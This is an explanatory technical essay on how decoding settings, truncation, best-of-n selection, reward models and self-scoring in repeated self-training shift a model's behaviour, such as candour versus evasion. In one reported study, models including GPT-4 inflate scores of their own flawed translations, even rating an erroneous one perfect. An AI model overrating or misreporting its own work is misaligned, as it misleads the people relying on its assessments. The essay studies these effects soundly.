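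Potraghloo and colleagues give an example in which the first token is a choice between two options with probabilities of 60 and 40 percent. After the 60 percent token, the two possible next tokens have probabilities of 90 and 10 percent. After the 40 percent token, they have probabilities of 50 percent each. Sampling at T = 0.5 lowers the 40 percent token's probability to 30.8 percent. Whole-text sharpening with α = 2 lowers it to 21.3 percent, because neither of that token's continuations is very probable.

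Applying temperature to each token and applying it to whole texts can also shift candour in opposite directions. Suppose "Honestly" leads to six candid answers, each with a probability of 10 percent, and "Wonderful" leads to one evasive answer with a probability of 40 percent. Sampling each token at T = 0.5 raises candour from 60 to 69 percent, because the first word determines whether the answer is candid. If the developer instead squares the probabilities of whole texts, the candid answers have a combined weight of 6 × 0.01 = 0.06 and the evasive one has 0.16, so candour falls to 27 percent.

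In *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) found a similar reversal in reasoning tasks. They had models solve each problem several times and took the most common answer. When they sharpened whole solutions with α = 4, accuracy fell in seven of nine combinations of model and test, by up to 18.5 points. Part of their explanation is that several moderately probable solutions can lead to the right answer while one very probable solution leads to a wrong one. Sharpening raises the probability of that one solution and lowers the combined probability of the others.

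They also found that the same exponent barely changes the answers to some problems but almost eliminates variety on others. For exponents just above 1, the change grows with the variance of the log-probabilities of the possible answers. A setting that has little effect on a few test prompts may therefore have a large effect on others.

The temperature setting in ordinary software acts on tokens, so few developers will sharpen the distribution over whole texts by accident, but some now do it on purpose. Karan and Du report that sampling from the sharpened distribution nearly matches reinforcement learning on several reasoning tests. Potraghloo and colleagues trained a model to produce such answers directly, and its score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, rose from 50 to 73 percent at temperature 1. A grader can check answers in mathematics, but if a developer used the same method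 on advice, it would tend to favour stock replies over advice the model can phrase in many ways.

### The temperature in classical distillation

Temperature has a different meaning in classical knowledge distillation, where a student model learns to match a teacher's full probability distribution. The developer softens both distributions with the same high temperature T during training, so that differences among improbable options count for more, then runs the student at temperature 1. If p is the teacher's distribution and q the student's, a perfect match means that q^(1/T) is proportional to p^(1/T). It follows that q = p, so a teacher with a 60/40 split between two options produces a student with the same split, whatever the training temperature.

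Sampling temperature changes only the teacher's distribution, so the student fits q to p^(1/T) and keeps the shift. The same happens in Potraghloo and colleagues' distillation run with the exponent of 1.14, where they applied the temperature to the teacher alone. A recipe that lists "temperature 2" could therefore preserve a model's behaviour rates or flatten them, depending on whether it also applies that temperature to the student's probabilities.

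### Truncation as a threshold

A temperature between 0 and 1 makes an improbable option rarer but never removes it, while truncation (top-k or nucleus sampling) can remove it in one round. Suppose a model begins 96 percent of its answers with "Honestly" and 4 percent with "Wonderful", and only the "Wonderful" answers are evasive. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 keeps only "Honestly", so one round removes the evasive answers from the training data. If the split is 94 to 6, the sampler keeps both words and their rates don't change.

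After truncation, the sampler rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens so that they sum to one. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 raises each of these probabilities by at most about 5%, because it divides them by a total of at least 0.95. Top-k sampling has no such limit. If 200 tokens are equally likely and k is 20, each remaining token becomes ten times as likely. Holtzman and colleagues point out that when k is large enough to include unsuitable tokens, rescaling makes those more likely too.

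So when a single token determines whether an answer is candid or evasive, neither p = 0.95 nor any k of at least 2 changes the 60/40 model, however many rounds the developer runs. This changes if the sampler applies a low temperature before truncating, which Aboulalaâ gives as the usual order. At T = 0.8, the share of evasive answers falls gradually to 8 percent after eight rounds. In the ninth, temperature alone would reduce it to 4.6 percent. That is below the 5 percent cutoff set by p = 0.95, so the sampler drops "Wonderful", the token that leads to evasive answers. Candour then jumps from 92 to 100 percent, a larger step than the earlier rounds would have suggested.

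Truncation alone can also compound over rounds of training if a behaviour has many openings. Suppose 70 percent of answers begin with one word, and the other 30 percent show a different behaviour and begin with one of ten other words, all equally likely. With p = 0.9, the sampler keeps the main word and seven of the ten. Rescaling raises the main word to 77 percent, so in the next round the sampler needs only four of the others to reach 90 percent. The second behaviour's share falls from 30 percent to 23, 15 and 8, and in the fourth round it disappears. If all the answers showing that behaviour had begun with the same word, its share would have stayed at 30 percent.

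The threshold applies to a token's probability in its context, so it can protect behaviour that is rare only because few prompts call for it. For example, if a model usually refuses to help someone secretly alter a relative's medication, truncation removes its occasional lapses and makes the refusal more reliable.

A token that top-k or nucleus sampling removes from the training data keeps some probability in the model. Training lowers that probability by smaller and smaller amounts as it falls, and it never reaches exactly zero.

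### Truncation in a five-round loop

Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, separated the effect of truncation from that of training. They had Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, answer 3,000 factual questions at temperature 1 with p = 0.95. They then fine-tuned it on its own answers and repeated this for five rounds of continual training.

They begin by showing that the neutrality of full sampling also holds for the training updates themselves. An answer y pulls the model's parameters in the direction ∇ log P(y), the change that makes y more probable. If the answers come from the model's own unaltered distribution, the average pull is

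Σ P(y) ∇ log P(y) = ∇ Σ P(y) = ∇ 1 = 0,

because the probabilities always sum to one. Any steady sharpening must come from a departure from this ideal. Their standard loop had two. It truncated the samples, and it trained on each answer twice, which pulls the model towards that particular answer.

Entropy on the model's own answers fell by 60 percent over four rounds. Switching off truncation raised the share of entropy that survived each round from 79.5 to 85.6 percent. Keeping truncation but training on each answer only once raised it to 94.4 percent. A control that trained twice on half of the answers, and so took the same number of steps as the single pass, kept 88.1 percent, so fewer training steps don't fully explain the benefit of a single pass. With both changes together, entropy stayed flat, but that version was run only once.

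The effect of truncation compounded from round to round, much as in the example with ten openings. At the start, the top token had at least 95 percent of the probability at 73 percent of steps, so nucleus sampling was the same as greedy decoding at those steps. After five rounds, this was true at 90 percent of steps.

A developer who chooses full sampling to keep a model's behaviour stable can therefore still sharpen it by training on the data twice, and in this experiment the second pass mattered more than the decoding rule. Other properties can also change while entropy stays flat. In the single run with both changes, the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions ended noticeably lower than it began. Sumit and colleagues measured confidence and accuracy, not values. Under the standard loop, overall accuracy hardly changed, but accuracy on the fifth of questions where the model was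 most confident fell from 87 to 80 percent.

### Self-distillation on code

Zhang, Bai and colleagues at Apple used these effects in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (2026). They had a model write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, at a chosen temperature and with truncation. They discarded empty answers and one-line stubs but didn't check whether the programs worked. Then they fine-tuned the model on the remaining solutions.

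The main test was LiveCodeBench v6, which has 131 competition problems. After training on its own outputs, sampled at T = 1.6 with k = 20 and p = 0.8, Qwen3-30B-Instruct solved 55.3 percent of the problems on a single attempt, up from 42.4 percent. With five attempts per problem, the share it solved at least once rose from 53.5 to 71.6 percent. The larger gain at five attempts suggests that the model kept a variety of approaches, because extra attempts would have helped less if it had only become surer of one. On the hardest problems, success within five attempts rose from 31 to 54 percent. All six models tested improved on single attempts, by 2 to 13 points.

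Zhang and colleagues also varied the original model's temperature to check whether their method was just another way of doing the same thing. The model's score stayed between 41.3 and 43.5 percent.

They then tested how the temperature used to generate the training text interacts with the temperature used to run the finished model. The algebra is the same as for repeated rounds. A model that perfectly fits text sampled at temperature T₁ and then runs at T₂ behaves like the original model at T₁ × T₂, since (p^(1/T₁))^(1/T₂) = p^(1/(T₁T₂)). They trained models on text sampled at temperatures from 0.5 to 2.0 without truncation and tested each model at temperatures from 0.6 to 1.5. A curve based only on the product of the two temperatures explained 75 percent of the variation in scores and peaked at a product near 1.2.

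This is evidence that the effect of sampling temperature carries over into the next model, as the compounding formula requires. It is weaker evidence that the full effect carries over, because the curve shows test scores rather than token probabilities, and a student that absorbed only part of the change might produce a similar curve.

Truncation raised the scores further. The best truncated setting in this sweep, with a training temperature of 2.0, k = 10 and a running temperature of 1.1, reached 49.7 percent. This is below the main run's 55.3 percent because the sweep used fewer training steps.

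The quality of the programs mattered little in a stress test. At T = 2.0 with no truncation, about 62 percent of the training answers contained no usable code, and many that started sensibly broke down into a jumble of languages. The model trained on them still reached 48.1 percent on a single attempt and 64 percent within five attempts. This result doesn't fit the product rule perfectly. A model that copied the data exactly would be equivalent to the original model at a higher temperature, and changing the original model's temperature had barely helped. Training probably changed the model in some way that the rule leaves out.

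### Positions that need precision and positions that need variety

Zhang and colleagues explain the gains by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At a "lock", only one continuation is right, as after "if n ==", but a long tail of wrong tokens still has some probability. At a "fork", several continuations are reasonable and lead to different solutions, such as starting a function with a loop or with a recursive call.

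A single temperature can't suit both locks and forks. Lowering it reduces errors at locks but makes the model take the same branch at nearly every fork. Raising it makes the model's choices at forks more varied but brings back the errors at locks.

Training on truncated, high-temperature samples affects locks and forks differently without having to identify them. At a lock, the right token usually reaches the nucleus threshold alone or with one other, so truncation removes the tail and leaves almost nothing for the high temperature to flatten. At a fork, several tokens survive truncation, and the high temperature evens out their probabilities. The loss function has a similar structure, with three parts. The first rewards the model for moving probability onto the surviving tokens. The second, when T is above 1, rewards it for spreading probability among them, and the third keeps that spread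 close to the original model's distribution.

Zhang and colleagues calculated exact success rates for a toy model with one fork and three locks on each path to success. The original model's success rate peaked at 8.3 percent, at a temperature of 0.64. Self-distillation raised the probability of the right token at each lock from 75 to 95 percent, which allowed a much higher temperature, and the success rate then peaked at 13.8 percent, at 2.09. The real model showed similar signs after self-distillation. It had less probability in the tail, and raising its temperature spread the choice over more tokens than before.

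No combination of temperature, top-k and top-p settings could do the same for the original model, because these methods can only cut off the ranked list of tokens and raise the remaining probabilities to the same exponent. Keeping a useful token ranked fifth therefore means also keeping the four above it, even if some of those are errors.

The method may not be reliable outside these settings. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on its own unfiltered code, and the trained model did worse than the original on two versions of LiveCodeBench. The model improved when they trained it on solutions it had first checked itself. They sampled at T = 0.8 with p = 0.95, and the lower temperature might explain why unfiltered training made the model worse. But Zhang and colleagues also used T = 0.8 for a Llama model, with a tighter nucleus of p = 0.8, and that model improved.

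### From code to conduct

Dilemmas plausibly have locks and forks too. When a model should refuse to help poison someone, the first words of its answer are a lock, and removing unlikely tokens there makes the model safer. The opening of an answer about a flawed business plan is more like a fork, where the model can go on to be candid or evasive. Evening out the probabilities at a fork is useful to a programmer, who can run a test to pick the one solution in five that works, but the woman who has quit her job gets only one answer and has no test for it.

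If the model copied its data exactly, the main settings for Qwen3-30B-Instruct, T = 1.6 and p = 0.8, would reduce candour from 60 percent to 56 percent in one round and 51 percent after five. Whether an undesirable behaviour grew or disappeared would depend on its starting probability, and in a choice between two openings the threshold is 9.8 percent. A harmful opening with a probability of 5 percent would disappear in the first round, while one at 15 percent would grow to 25 percent and then to 34. These figures follow from the algebra. Zhang and colleagues ran a single round, scored only programs and other test answers, and didn't measure candour, refusals or any other value, so their results can't show whether a real model would change this way.

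Zhang and colleagues' checks on other tasks give some reason to test models on prompts unlike those in the training data. The two 30-billion-parameter models' scores in mathematics and general knowledge changed by no more than about two points, but the smaller models' scores were less stable. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 4.7 to 0.3 percent on a mathematics competition. When the researchers read its answers, they found that it often wrote a block of code without giving the number, a habit carried over from programming problems.

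## Best-of-n and other selection by a score

Best-of-n samples n answers and keeps only the one with the highest score, so it favours whatever scores highly, even if the model rarely produces it. Greedy decoding and low temperatures instead favour what is already probable under the model.

Suppose that half of the 60/40 model's evasive answers, or 20 percent of all its answers, advise the user to trust her instincts, and that the scorer rates these answers above all others. With n = 4, the winner lacks this advice only if all four answers lack it, which has a probability of 0.8⁴, or 41 percent. The other 59 percent of the training answers contain the advice. If the next model copies those frequencies and the developer repeats the procedure, the probability that all four answers lack the advice is 0.41⁴, or about 3 percent, so 97 percent of the new training answers contain it. If the scorer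 has no preference among the remaining answers, the share of candid answers falls from 60 percent to 31 percent after the first round and 2 percent after the second.

The table applies the same arithmetic to other starting rates, with n = 4 in every round.

| Starting rate of the behaviour | Scorer ranks it | After 1 round | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | above everything else | 3.9% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
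| 20% | above everything else | 59.0% | 97.2% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | above everything else | 97.4% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | below everything else | 13.0% | 0.03% | under 0.001% |

While a behaviour that the score favours is rare, each round of best-of-n multiplies its rate by about n. Best-of-4 can make a 1 percent option the usual answer by the fourth round, whereas a temperature of 0.8 would nearly eliminate the same option within five rounds.

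Incomplete training slows this down. If each model closes half the gap between its old rate and the rate in its data, the behaviour rises from 20 percent to 40, 63 and 81 percent over three rounds. The result also depends on how the behaviour is spread over prompts, because the scorer compares answers to the same prompt. The 59 percent figure is for a model that gives the advice 20 percent of the time on every prompt. If the model always gives the advice on a fifth of the prompts and never on the rest, the answers to any one prompt either all contain the advice or all lack it, so best-of-n leaves the rate at 20 percent.

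### What selection does to the distribution

For a given prompt, let F(s) be the share of the model's answers that score s or less. The winner scores s or less only if all n answers do, and since the draws are independent, that has probability F(s)ⁿ. Selection therefore replaces F with Fⁿ. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the matching formula for a single answer y. If no two answers have the same score, y wins with probability

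F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ,

where F(y) is the share of answers that score no higher than y and F⁻(y) is the share that score strictly lower.

A model that learns this distribution perfectly starts the next round with Fⁿ in place of F. Selecting again gives (Fⁿ)ⁿ, or F to the power n². After k rounds the exponent is nᵏ, so k rounds of best-of-n give the same result as one round of best-of-nᵏ on the original model. For example, three rounds of best-of-4 are equivalent to one round of best-of-64. This holds only if the scorer ranks answers the same way in every round.

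Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind turned this identity into a training method in *BOND*. They keep n small, often at 2, train the model to imitate its own best-of-n answers, and then repeat from the improved model. They prefer this to a single large n partly because a large n takes more compute and can lead the model to exploit flaws in the scorer. But the identity implies that a small n limits the change in a behaviour's rate only if the developer stops early. With n = 2, the behaviour that starts at 20 percent rises to 36, 59, 83 and 97 percent over four rounds.

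Only the order of the scores affects which answer is selected. A scorer that gives every evasive answer 7.01 and every candid one 7.00 produces the same training data as one that gives them 10 and 1. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that relying on ranks makes a model less likely to exploit a faulty reward, since an extremely high score counts no more than one that is barely the highest. But a slight preference, if it is consistent, also has as much effect as a strong one.

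### A limit on each round's change

There is a standard formula for how far best-of-n moves a model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the selected answers from the original ones. To derive it, describe each answer by its rank u, the share of answers that score no higher. For the original model, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. After selection its density is n uⁿ⁻¹, so the divergence is the average of log(n uⁿ⁻¹) over the winners. The average of log u over the winners is −1/n, which gives

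log n + (n − 1)(−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 4 this is 0.64, and for n = 16 it is 1.84.

Several papers had treated the formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper bound for a model with finitely many possible answers, all with different scores. The bound is nearly exact when each answer is so improbable that the n draws almost never repeat a text. When repeats are common, it can be far too high. If a model has only two possible answers and gives each half the time, the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69, but at n = 1,000 the formula gives 5.9. The divergence should therefore be close to the bound when a model gives long, varied advice, but may be well below it when the model has a stock reply.

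The bound compares each model with its immediate predecessor, and adding the bounds for successive rounds does not give a bound on their combined effect. Two rounds of best-of-4 have individual limits of 0.64, which sum to 1.27, but the limit on their combined effect is 1.84, the same as for one round of best-of-16.

Developers often take a small divergence as a sign that a model has kept its abilities, but it is a weaker sign that any particular behaviour has stayed the same. The jump from 20 to 59 percent fits within a divergence of 0.64, since that change alone accounts for only 0.36. The first calculation gives a more useful limit on value drift. If a behaviour has rate p on a prompt, its rate after one round can't exceed 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, however the samples are scored, and a behaviour that never appears in the samples can't be selected.

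### Scorers that ignore the behaviour

If answers with and without a behaviour have the same distribution of scores, selection leaves the behaviour's rate at 20 percent on average. The rate still varies by chance, and only the selected answers count towards the sample size. A developer who draws 4,000 answers and keeps 1,000 therefore gets the random walk for N = 1,000.

Best-of-n can favour a behaviour even when answers with and without it have the same average score. Suppose both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same mean, but the scores of answers that show the behaviour are twice as spread out. With n = 4, the behaviour goes from 20 percent of answers to 26 percent after one round and 49 percent after two, because the highest of several scores tends to come from the more variable group. This might happen with blunt criticism, if raters love it or hate it depending on the phrasing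 but consistently find praise acceptable.

More often, a scorer rewards something that happens to accompany the behaviour. If it scores only length, and answers with the behaviour are on average one standard deviation longer, the rate rises from 20 percent to 38, 56 and 70 percent over three rounds of best-of-4. The rise is slower than when the scorer always ranks answers with the behaviour higher, because some long answers lack it, but it happens without the scorer measuring the behaviour at all. A scorer that rewards a confident tone would reduce candour in the same way if an answer that lists risks sounds less sure than one that tells the user to follow her dream.

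### Repeated training on curated samples

People who choose among outputs don't always pick the one they like most. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed a softer kind of selection, with image generators in mind that offer a user four pictures and pass the chosen one into a later training set. In their model, each of K candidates has a reward r, and the user picks candidate x with a probability proportional to e^r(x). With very many candidates, one round of perfect learning gives

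new probability of x = old probability of x × e^r(x) / (average of e^r).

If the behaviour that starts at 20 percent has a reward one unit higher than everything else, each round multiplies its odds by e, or about 2.72. Its rate rises to 40 percent after one round, 65 percent after two and 97 percent after five. Ferbach and colleagues point out that t rounds have the same result as reinforcement learning from human feedback with a penalty of strength 1/t for straying from the original model. Ordinary training on the chosen samples is enough to cause this optimisation, even if the developer doesn't intend it.

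They also prove, for any K of at least two, that the average of e^r rises each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. The model therefore changes quickly when its outputs differ a lot in reward, and more slowly as they become closer in reward. In the end, all the probability lies on the outputs with the highest reward the first model could reach, and those outputs keep their original proportions relative to each other. If candid and evasive answers could both earn the top score, the loop would end with whatever mixture the first model had among its top-scoring answers, which need not be 60/40.

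Their image experiments show both intended and accidental drift. They started with a generator trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of equal size. In each of ten rounds, they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an airplane, the generator ended up producing almost only airplanes. They then changed the reward to the classifier's confidence in its most probable class, whichever class that was. The shares of the ten classes still grew steadily more unequal, because the classifier's confidence is higher for some classes than others. This is the clearest demonstration of the correlated-score problem, although it involves images rather than behavior.

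In a run where two thirds of the training data were real pictures, the real data kept the class shares roughly equal, and the average reward rose and then levelled off. Ferbach and colleagues prove a limit on the total drift for mixtures of real and curated data, but only when curated samples are a small part of the data. With four candidates per choice, the curated share has to be below a quarter.

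For best-of-4, we can calculate where the model settles if people write part of each round's data and their data shows the behaviour at its original rate of 20 percent. If people write 20 percent of the data, the model ends up showing the behaviour 84 percent of the time. That rate falls to 59 percent if they write half the data, and to 32 percent if they write 80 percent. This loop has only one stable level, unlike greedy decoding, which has two, so the model's starting rate doesn't affect where it ends.

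*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) extends the CIFAR-10 experiment to hostile human curators, who deliberately pick against the usual preference. It reports that their choices misdirected the training loop, and that mixing in a limited amount of real data did not prevent this.

### When an outside check decides

Training on selected answers is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes it as generating candidate answers, filtering them with a reward model, and fine-tuning on the top ones with the same loss as in ordinary instruction training. The filter can also be a test. (Repeated preference training uses scores too, but it also pushes the model away from the losing answers.)

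A pass/fail test can stop changing the model after one round of training, whereas best-of-n on a graded score can keep changing it as long as some answers score higher than others. Suppose a program recomputes every figure in an answer about a business plan and rejects answers with a mistake. Evasive answers contain no figures, so they always pass, while candid ones pass 80 percent of the time. Training on everything that passes lowers the share of candid answers from 60 percent to 0.48/0.88, or about 55 percent. If the next model matches the distribution of accepted answers perfectly, all its answers pass and the share stays at 55 percent.

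Real models keep making mistakes, so a test still removes answers in later rounds. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when the verifier is somewhat wrong. Its theory uses linear regression, in which a model estimates coefficients, generates noisy data from them, and is retrained on the data the verifier accepts. The verifier has its own estimate of the coefficients and accepts any point close enough to what that estimate predicts.

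In the first rounds, filtering can reduce the error, because it removes much of the noise and the verifier adds information that the model lacks. Over many rounds, however, the estimate converges to the verifier's own coefficients, so the model ends up with the same error as the verifier, and early gains can stall or reverse. The verifier's strictness affects how fast the estimate converges but not what it converges to. The linear model adds fresh noise to its data every round, so there is always something for the verifier to remove, and a slight bias in what it removes keeps shifting the estimate.

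Yi and colleagues saw the early gains in an image model too. They trained it on 500 handwritten digits and then for 40 rounds on its own output. The digits degraded badly without a verifier, but with one they became sharper and looked comparable to those of a model trained on all 60,000 real examples.

So an outside check is good at preventing drift in whatever it measures. A unit test has almost no bias about whether a program works, but the tone of the comments or the treatment of the user can still shift by chance or because it correlates with passing the test, as in the example with the figures.

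### Llama 2 and the learned reward model

No test can decide whether advice to an anxious founder is good, so developers use reward models. Meta's Llama 2 is an unusually well-documented case of several rounds of selection by a reward model. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes five successive versions of the chat model, RLHF-V1 to V5. Through V4, Meta used only rejection-sampling fine-tuning. In each round, the latest 70-billion-parameter model wrote K answers to each prompt, the best available reward model scored them, and the top answer became the training target. The smaller chat models trained on answers selected from the largest one, so they also inherited the habits that selection had favored in it.

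Up to V3, each version's training data came only from the version immediately before it. The models improved overall, but some abilities got worse. For example, V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines of poetry. From then on, the team also included the best answers from all earlier rounds, and they report that this considerably improved performance and dealt with the lost abilities. They noticed the problem by reading outputs and give no figures, so the evidence is weaker than its frequent citation might suggest.

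They do not identify the cause. Each new version started again from the base model, so an ability could pass from one version to the next only through the selected answers. If few prompts asked for verse, or if the reward model gave little weight to rhyme, those answers would contain less and less rhyming verse. Keeping selected answers from earlier rounds resembles the accumulation of data in the experiments of Gerstgrasser and colleagues. But the resulting pool favors what earlier reward models scored highly, and it contains no examples of a habit that was never selected.

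On Meta's own helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness reward model agreed with human raters 80.7 percent of the time when they found one answer significantly better. When they found the difference negligible or were unsure, it agreed 54.7 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Best-of-n still selects one answer when the candidates are close, so any consistent bias in the reward model then determines the choice. If people find a candid answer and an encouraging one about equally good, the training data may consist almost entirely of whichever kind the reward model scores slightly higher.

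Touvron and colleagues knew that a measure can become unreliable once it is a target. They collected fresh human comparisons between rounds and retrained the reward model on them. They also checked progress with a second reward model trained on public data, and saw no divergence between the two. However, their own reward model scored their chat model further ahead of ChatGPT than GPT-4 did as a judge, which suggests some bias. Retraining the scorer also means the F-to-the-nᵏ rule no longer holds, since a bias that changes from round to round has less chance to compound.

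During Llama 2's training, the best temperature for finding high-scoring answers rose, so the team had to keep readjusting it. It reached between 1.2 and 1.3 when the team drew 10 to 100 answers.

### The model as its own scorer

A developer with neither a test nor human ratings can let the model score its own answers. This could help even though the model gains no new information. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, argue that a model can often recognise a good answer more easily than it can produce one. They study sharpening with the simplest self-rating, the log-probability that the model assigns to the whole answer.

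Their main method draws N answers to each prompt, keeps the most probable and fine-tunes the model on these winners. The goal is a model that nearly always gives the single most probable answer. How hard this is depends on a coverage coefficient,

C = average over prompts of 1/(probability of the most probable answer).

If the most probable answer has a 2 percent chance on every prompt, C is 50, and about 149 draws per prompt would include that answer for 95 percent of prompts. Prompts usually differ, though, and a few whose most probable answer is still extremely unlikely can account for most of C. Huang and colleagues prove a theorem that covers this harder case. Given enough prompts and a model able to represent the selected answers, an N of order C/ε, up to a logarithmic factor, is enough to succeed on all but a share ε of prompts. They also prove that, in the worst case, any method that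 can only draw answers and read their probabilities needs a total number of draws that grows roughly in proportion to C.

The theorem guarantees that the model will assign more probability to its most probable answer, but not that this answer is a good one. Huang and colleagues tested answer quality experimentally by drawing 50 answers per question at temperature 1 from seven language models on mathematics, logic and science questions, and from an eighth model on an arithmetic game. Picking the most probable of these answers beat a single random sample in every combination of model and task, and on each task it beat greedy decoding for at least one model. Correct answers tended to have higher probabilities than incorrect ones.

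They then fine-tuned two of the models on the winners. The table gives the relative improvement in accuracy over the original model's greedy answers.

| Model | Test | Improvement in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini | MATH, competition problems | 19.2% |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | GSM8K, grade-school problems | 1.8% |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | ProntoQA, logic puzzles | 12.5% |
| Mistral-7B | MATH | 8.9% |

The gains are somewhat overstated, because Huang and colleagues chose combinations that had already done well without training and reported each run's best checkpoint. They trained for only one round.

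Some of the failures matter more for value drift. When gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct solved grade-school problems, drawing more answers made the results worse. Short answers tend to be more probable, so selecting by log-probability favoured ones that skipped the reasoning. Dividing the log-probability by the answer's length, or choosing the most common final answer, generally brought larger gains.

Advice has no final answer to count, and selecting by probability can favour the wrong kind of text. In the earlier example, the model gives candid answers 60 percent of the time, spread over 200 wordings, and evasive answers 40 percent of the time, spread over 20, so every evasive wording is more probable than any candid one. Best-of-4 by the model's own likelihood lowers candour from 60 to 13 percent in one round and to 0.03 percent in two.

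A model can also grade answers in words, as a human judge would. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured how much models overrate their own work. They had each model translate sentences, then criticise and revise its translations over ten steps. The model kept a revision only if it gave the new version a higher score, so each step selected by the model's own score. Scores ran from 0 for a perfect translation down to −25, and self-bias was the model's score minus the true one.

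For translation from Yoruba into English, a human rater scored 50 translations by each of three models before and after the ten steps. GPT-4's self-bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points, Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6 and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9. The translations had not measurably improved in accuracy, though they scored higher on an automatic measure of fluency. One sentence was about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic. GPT-4 translated it as "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes". After two revisions that kept the mistakes, GPT-4 gave its translation a perfect score, while the human rater gave it −11.

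Xu and colleagues trace part of the bias to style. They had the models paraphrase translations by another system. GPT-4 and Gemini had underrated the original translations, but after paraphrasing, their ratings rose relative to the true quality, mostly because the paraphrases were worse and the ratings didn't reflect that.

When LLaMA2-7B chose the best of its own translations, its self-bias rose from 8.8 points with one candidate to 14.1 with four and 20.9 with 32. Some of this increase would happen with any noisy judge, because the top-scoring candidate is often one whose score is too high by luck. If all candidates were equally good and the judge's errors followed a bell curve, the winner's score would be too high by about one standard deviation of those errors with four candidates and two with 32. The measurements don't separate this effect from real favouritism, but both put overrated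 answers into the training data.

Feedback from a separate model that could see a reference translation reduced the bias and led to actual improvements. Larger size also helped, as the bias of the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA2 levelled off after five steps, while that of the two smaller versions kept growing. Xu and colleagues changed no weights, so they did not test the prediction that a model trained on its self-chosen answers becomes a more biased judge.

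### Keeping variety under selection

Selection by score can remove variety even when every selected answer is good. Each answer is scored separately, so a hundred answers that all use the best approach rank above a hundred that each use a different, decent one. *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals* (2026) reports that methods which score items one at a time collapsed on generative tasks as the pool of candidates became more synthetic. Methods that value an item by what it adds to the rest of the selected group kept a better balance of quality and diversity. Relations between items needed more weight as the pool became more synthetic.

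A simpler remedy uses the score only as a minimum. For a task that asks for everyday sentences containing given words, *Synthetic Data Generation for Training Diversified Commonsense Reasoning Models* (2026) first discards candidates below a quality threshold, then picks varied ones from the rest. Models fine-tuned on the selected data improved in both quality and diversity, and did better than models trained on human-written examples. A threshold removes bad answers without ranking the acceptable ones against each other, but selecting for variety afterwards will also change how often each behaviour appears.

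The choice of score matters for the same reason. *No Model Required* (2026) compares two filters in a loop of repeated fine-tuning. One uses the model's log-probabilities, the kind of score that Huang and colleagues studied, and the other estimates entropy from the text alone. The text-based filter limited collapse better.

In *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026) change what the model samples before any selection. They observe that independent samples are often surface variations on one approach, so keeping the correct ones mainly reinforces the approach the model already prefers. They asked a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to list several distinct approaches to a programming problem, then write one solution for each. In a variant, the model drew up a tree of decisions and followed different branches. The training examples contained only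 the original problem and the solution.

Training and testing both used problems that the original model solved at most twice in 64 attempts. The table shows averages over two tests not used in training.

| Training data | Solved within 8 attempts | Solved within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.9% | 5.2% |
| Correct solutions from 4 independent samples per problem | 1.1% | 5.2% |
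| Correct solutions from 64 independent samples per problem | 1.8% | 6.5% |
| Correct solutions from 4 listed approaches | 7.6% | 17.5% |
| Incorrect solutions from 4 listed approaches | 5.4% | 14.8% |

Training on wrong solutions that used varied approaches worked better than training on correct solutions from independent sampling, even when independent sampling had 16 times as many samples. Raising the temperature to 1.5 helped independent sampling only a little, bringing the share of problems solved within eight attempts to 2.1 percent. On these problems, the range of approaches in the data mattered more than filtering for correctness. The problems were chosen to be hard, and the model's default approach usually fails on them, so the advantage of varied approaches should be smaller where the default works.

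Listing approaches also changes how often each one appears. A rare algorithm gets as many solutions as a common one, which is useful when a test can later pick out the program that works. In the example of the woman's business plan, a list with one candid and one evasive approach would produce equal numbers of candid and evasive answers, so the candid share would fall from 60 percent to 50 percent before any scorer ranked them.

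## Decoding prompts and decoding answers in self-instruct pipelines

So far the prompts have been fixed, and the decoding rule has applied only to the answers. In many pipelines a model writes the prompts too, so the developer chooses two decoding rules. The rule for prompts affects which situations appear in the training data, and the rule for answers affects what the model does in each one.

Let w(x) be the share of training examples that use prompt x. The training loss is an average over prompts, weighted by w(x). If narrow decoding of prompts reduces w(x) to zero, the loss has no term for x, and the data no longer constrain how the model responds to it. Narrow decoding of answers keeps x in the data but pairs it with only one response.

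Suppose a developer has the 60/40 model write messages from people who want advice, and the opening word determines the topic. Under full sampling, 40 percent of the messages would be about careers, 30 percent about relationships, 20 percent about money, 8 percent about illness and 2 percent about whether to hide a terminal diagnosis from a parent. The developer generates 10,000 messages at T = 0.7 with p = 0.5. Careers and relationships together pass the threshold, so the sampler drops every other topic. Full sampling would have produced about 200 messages about the diagnosis, but this run produces none, and none about money either.

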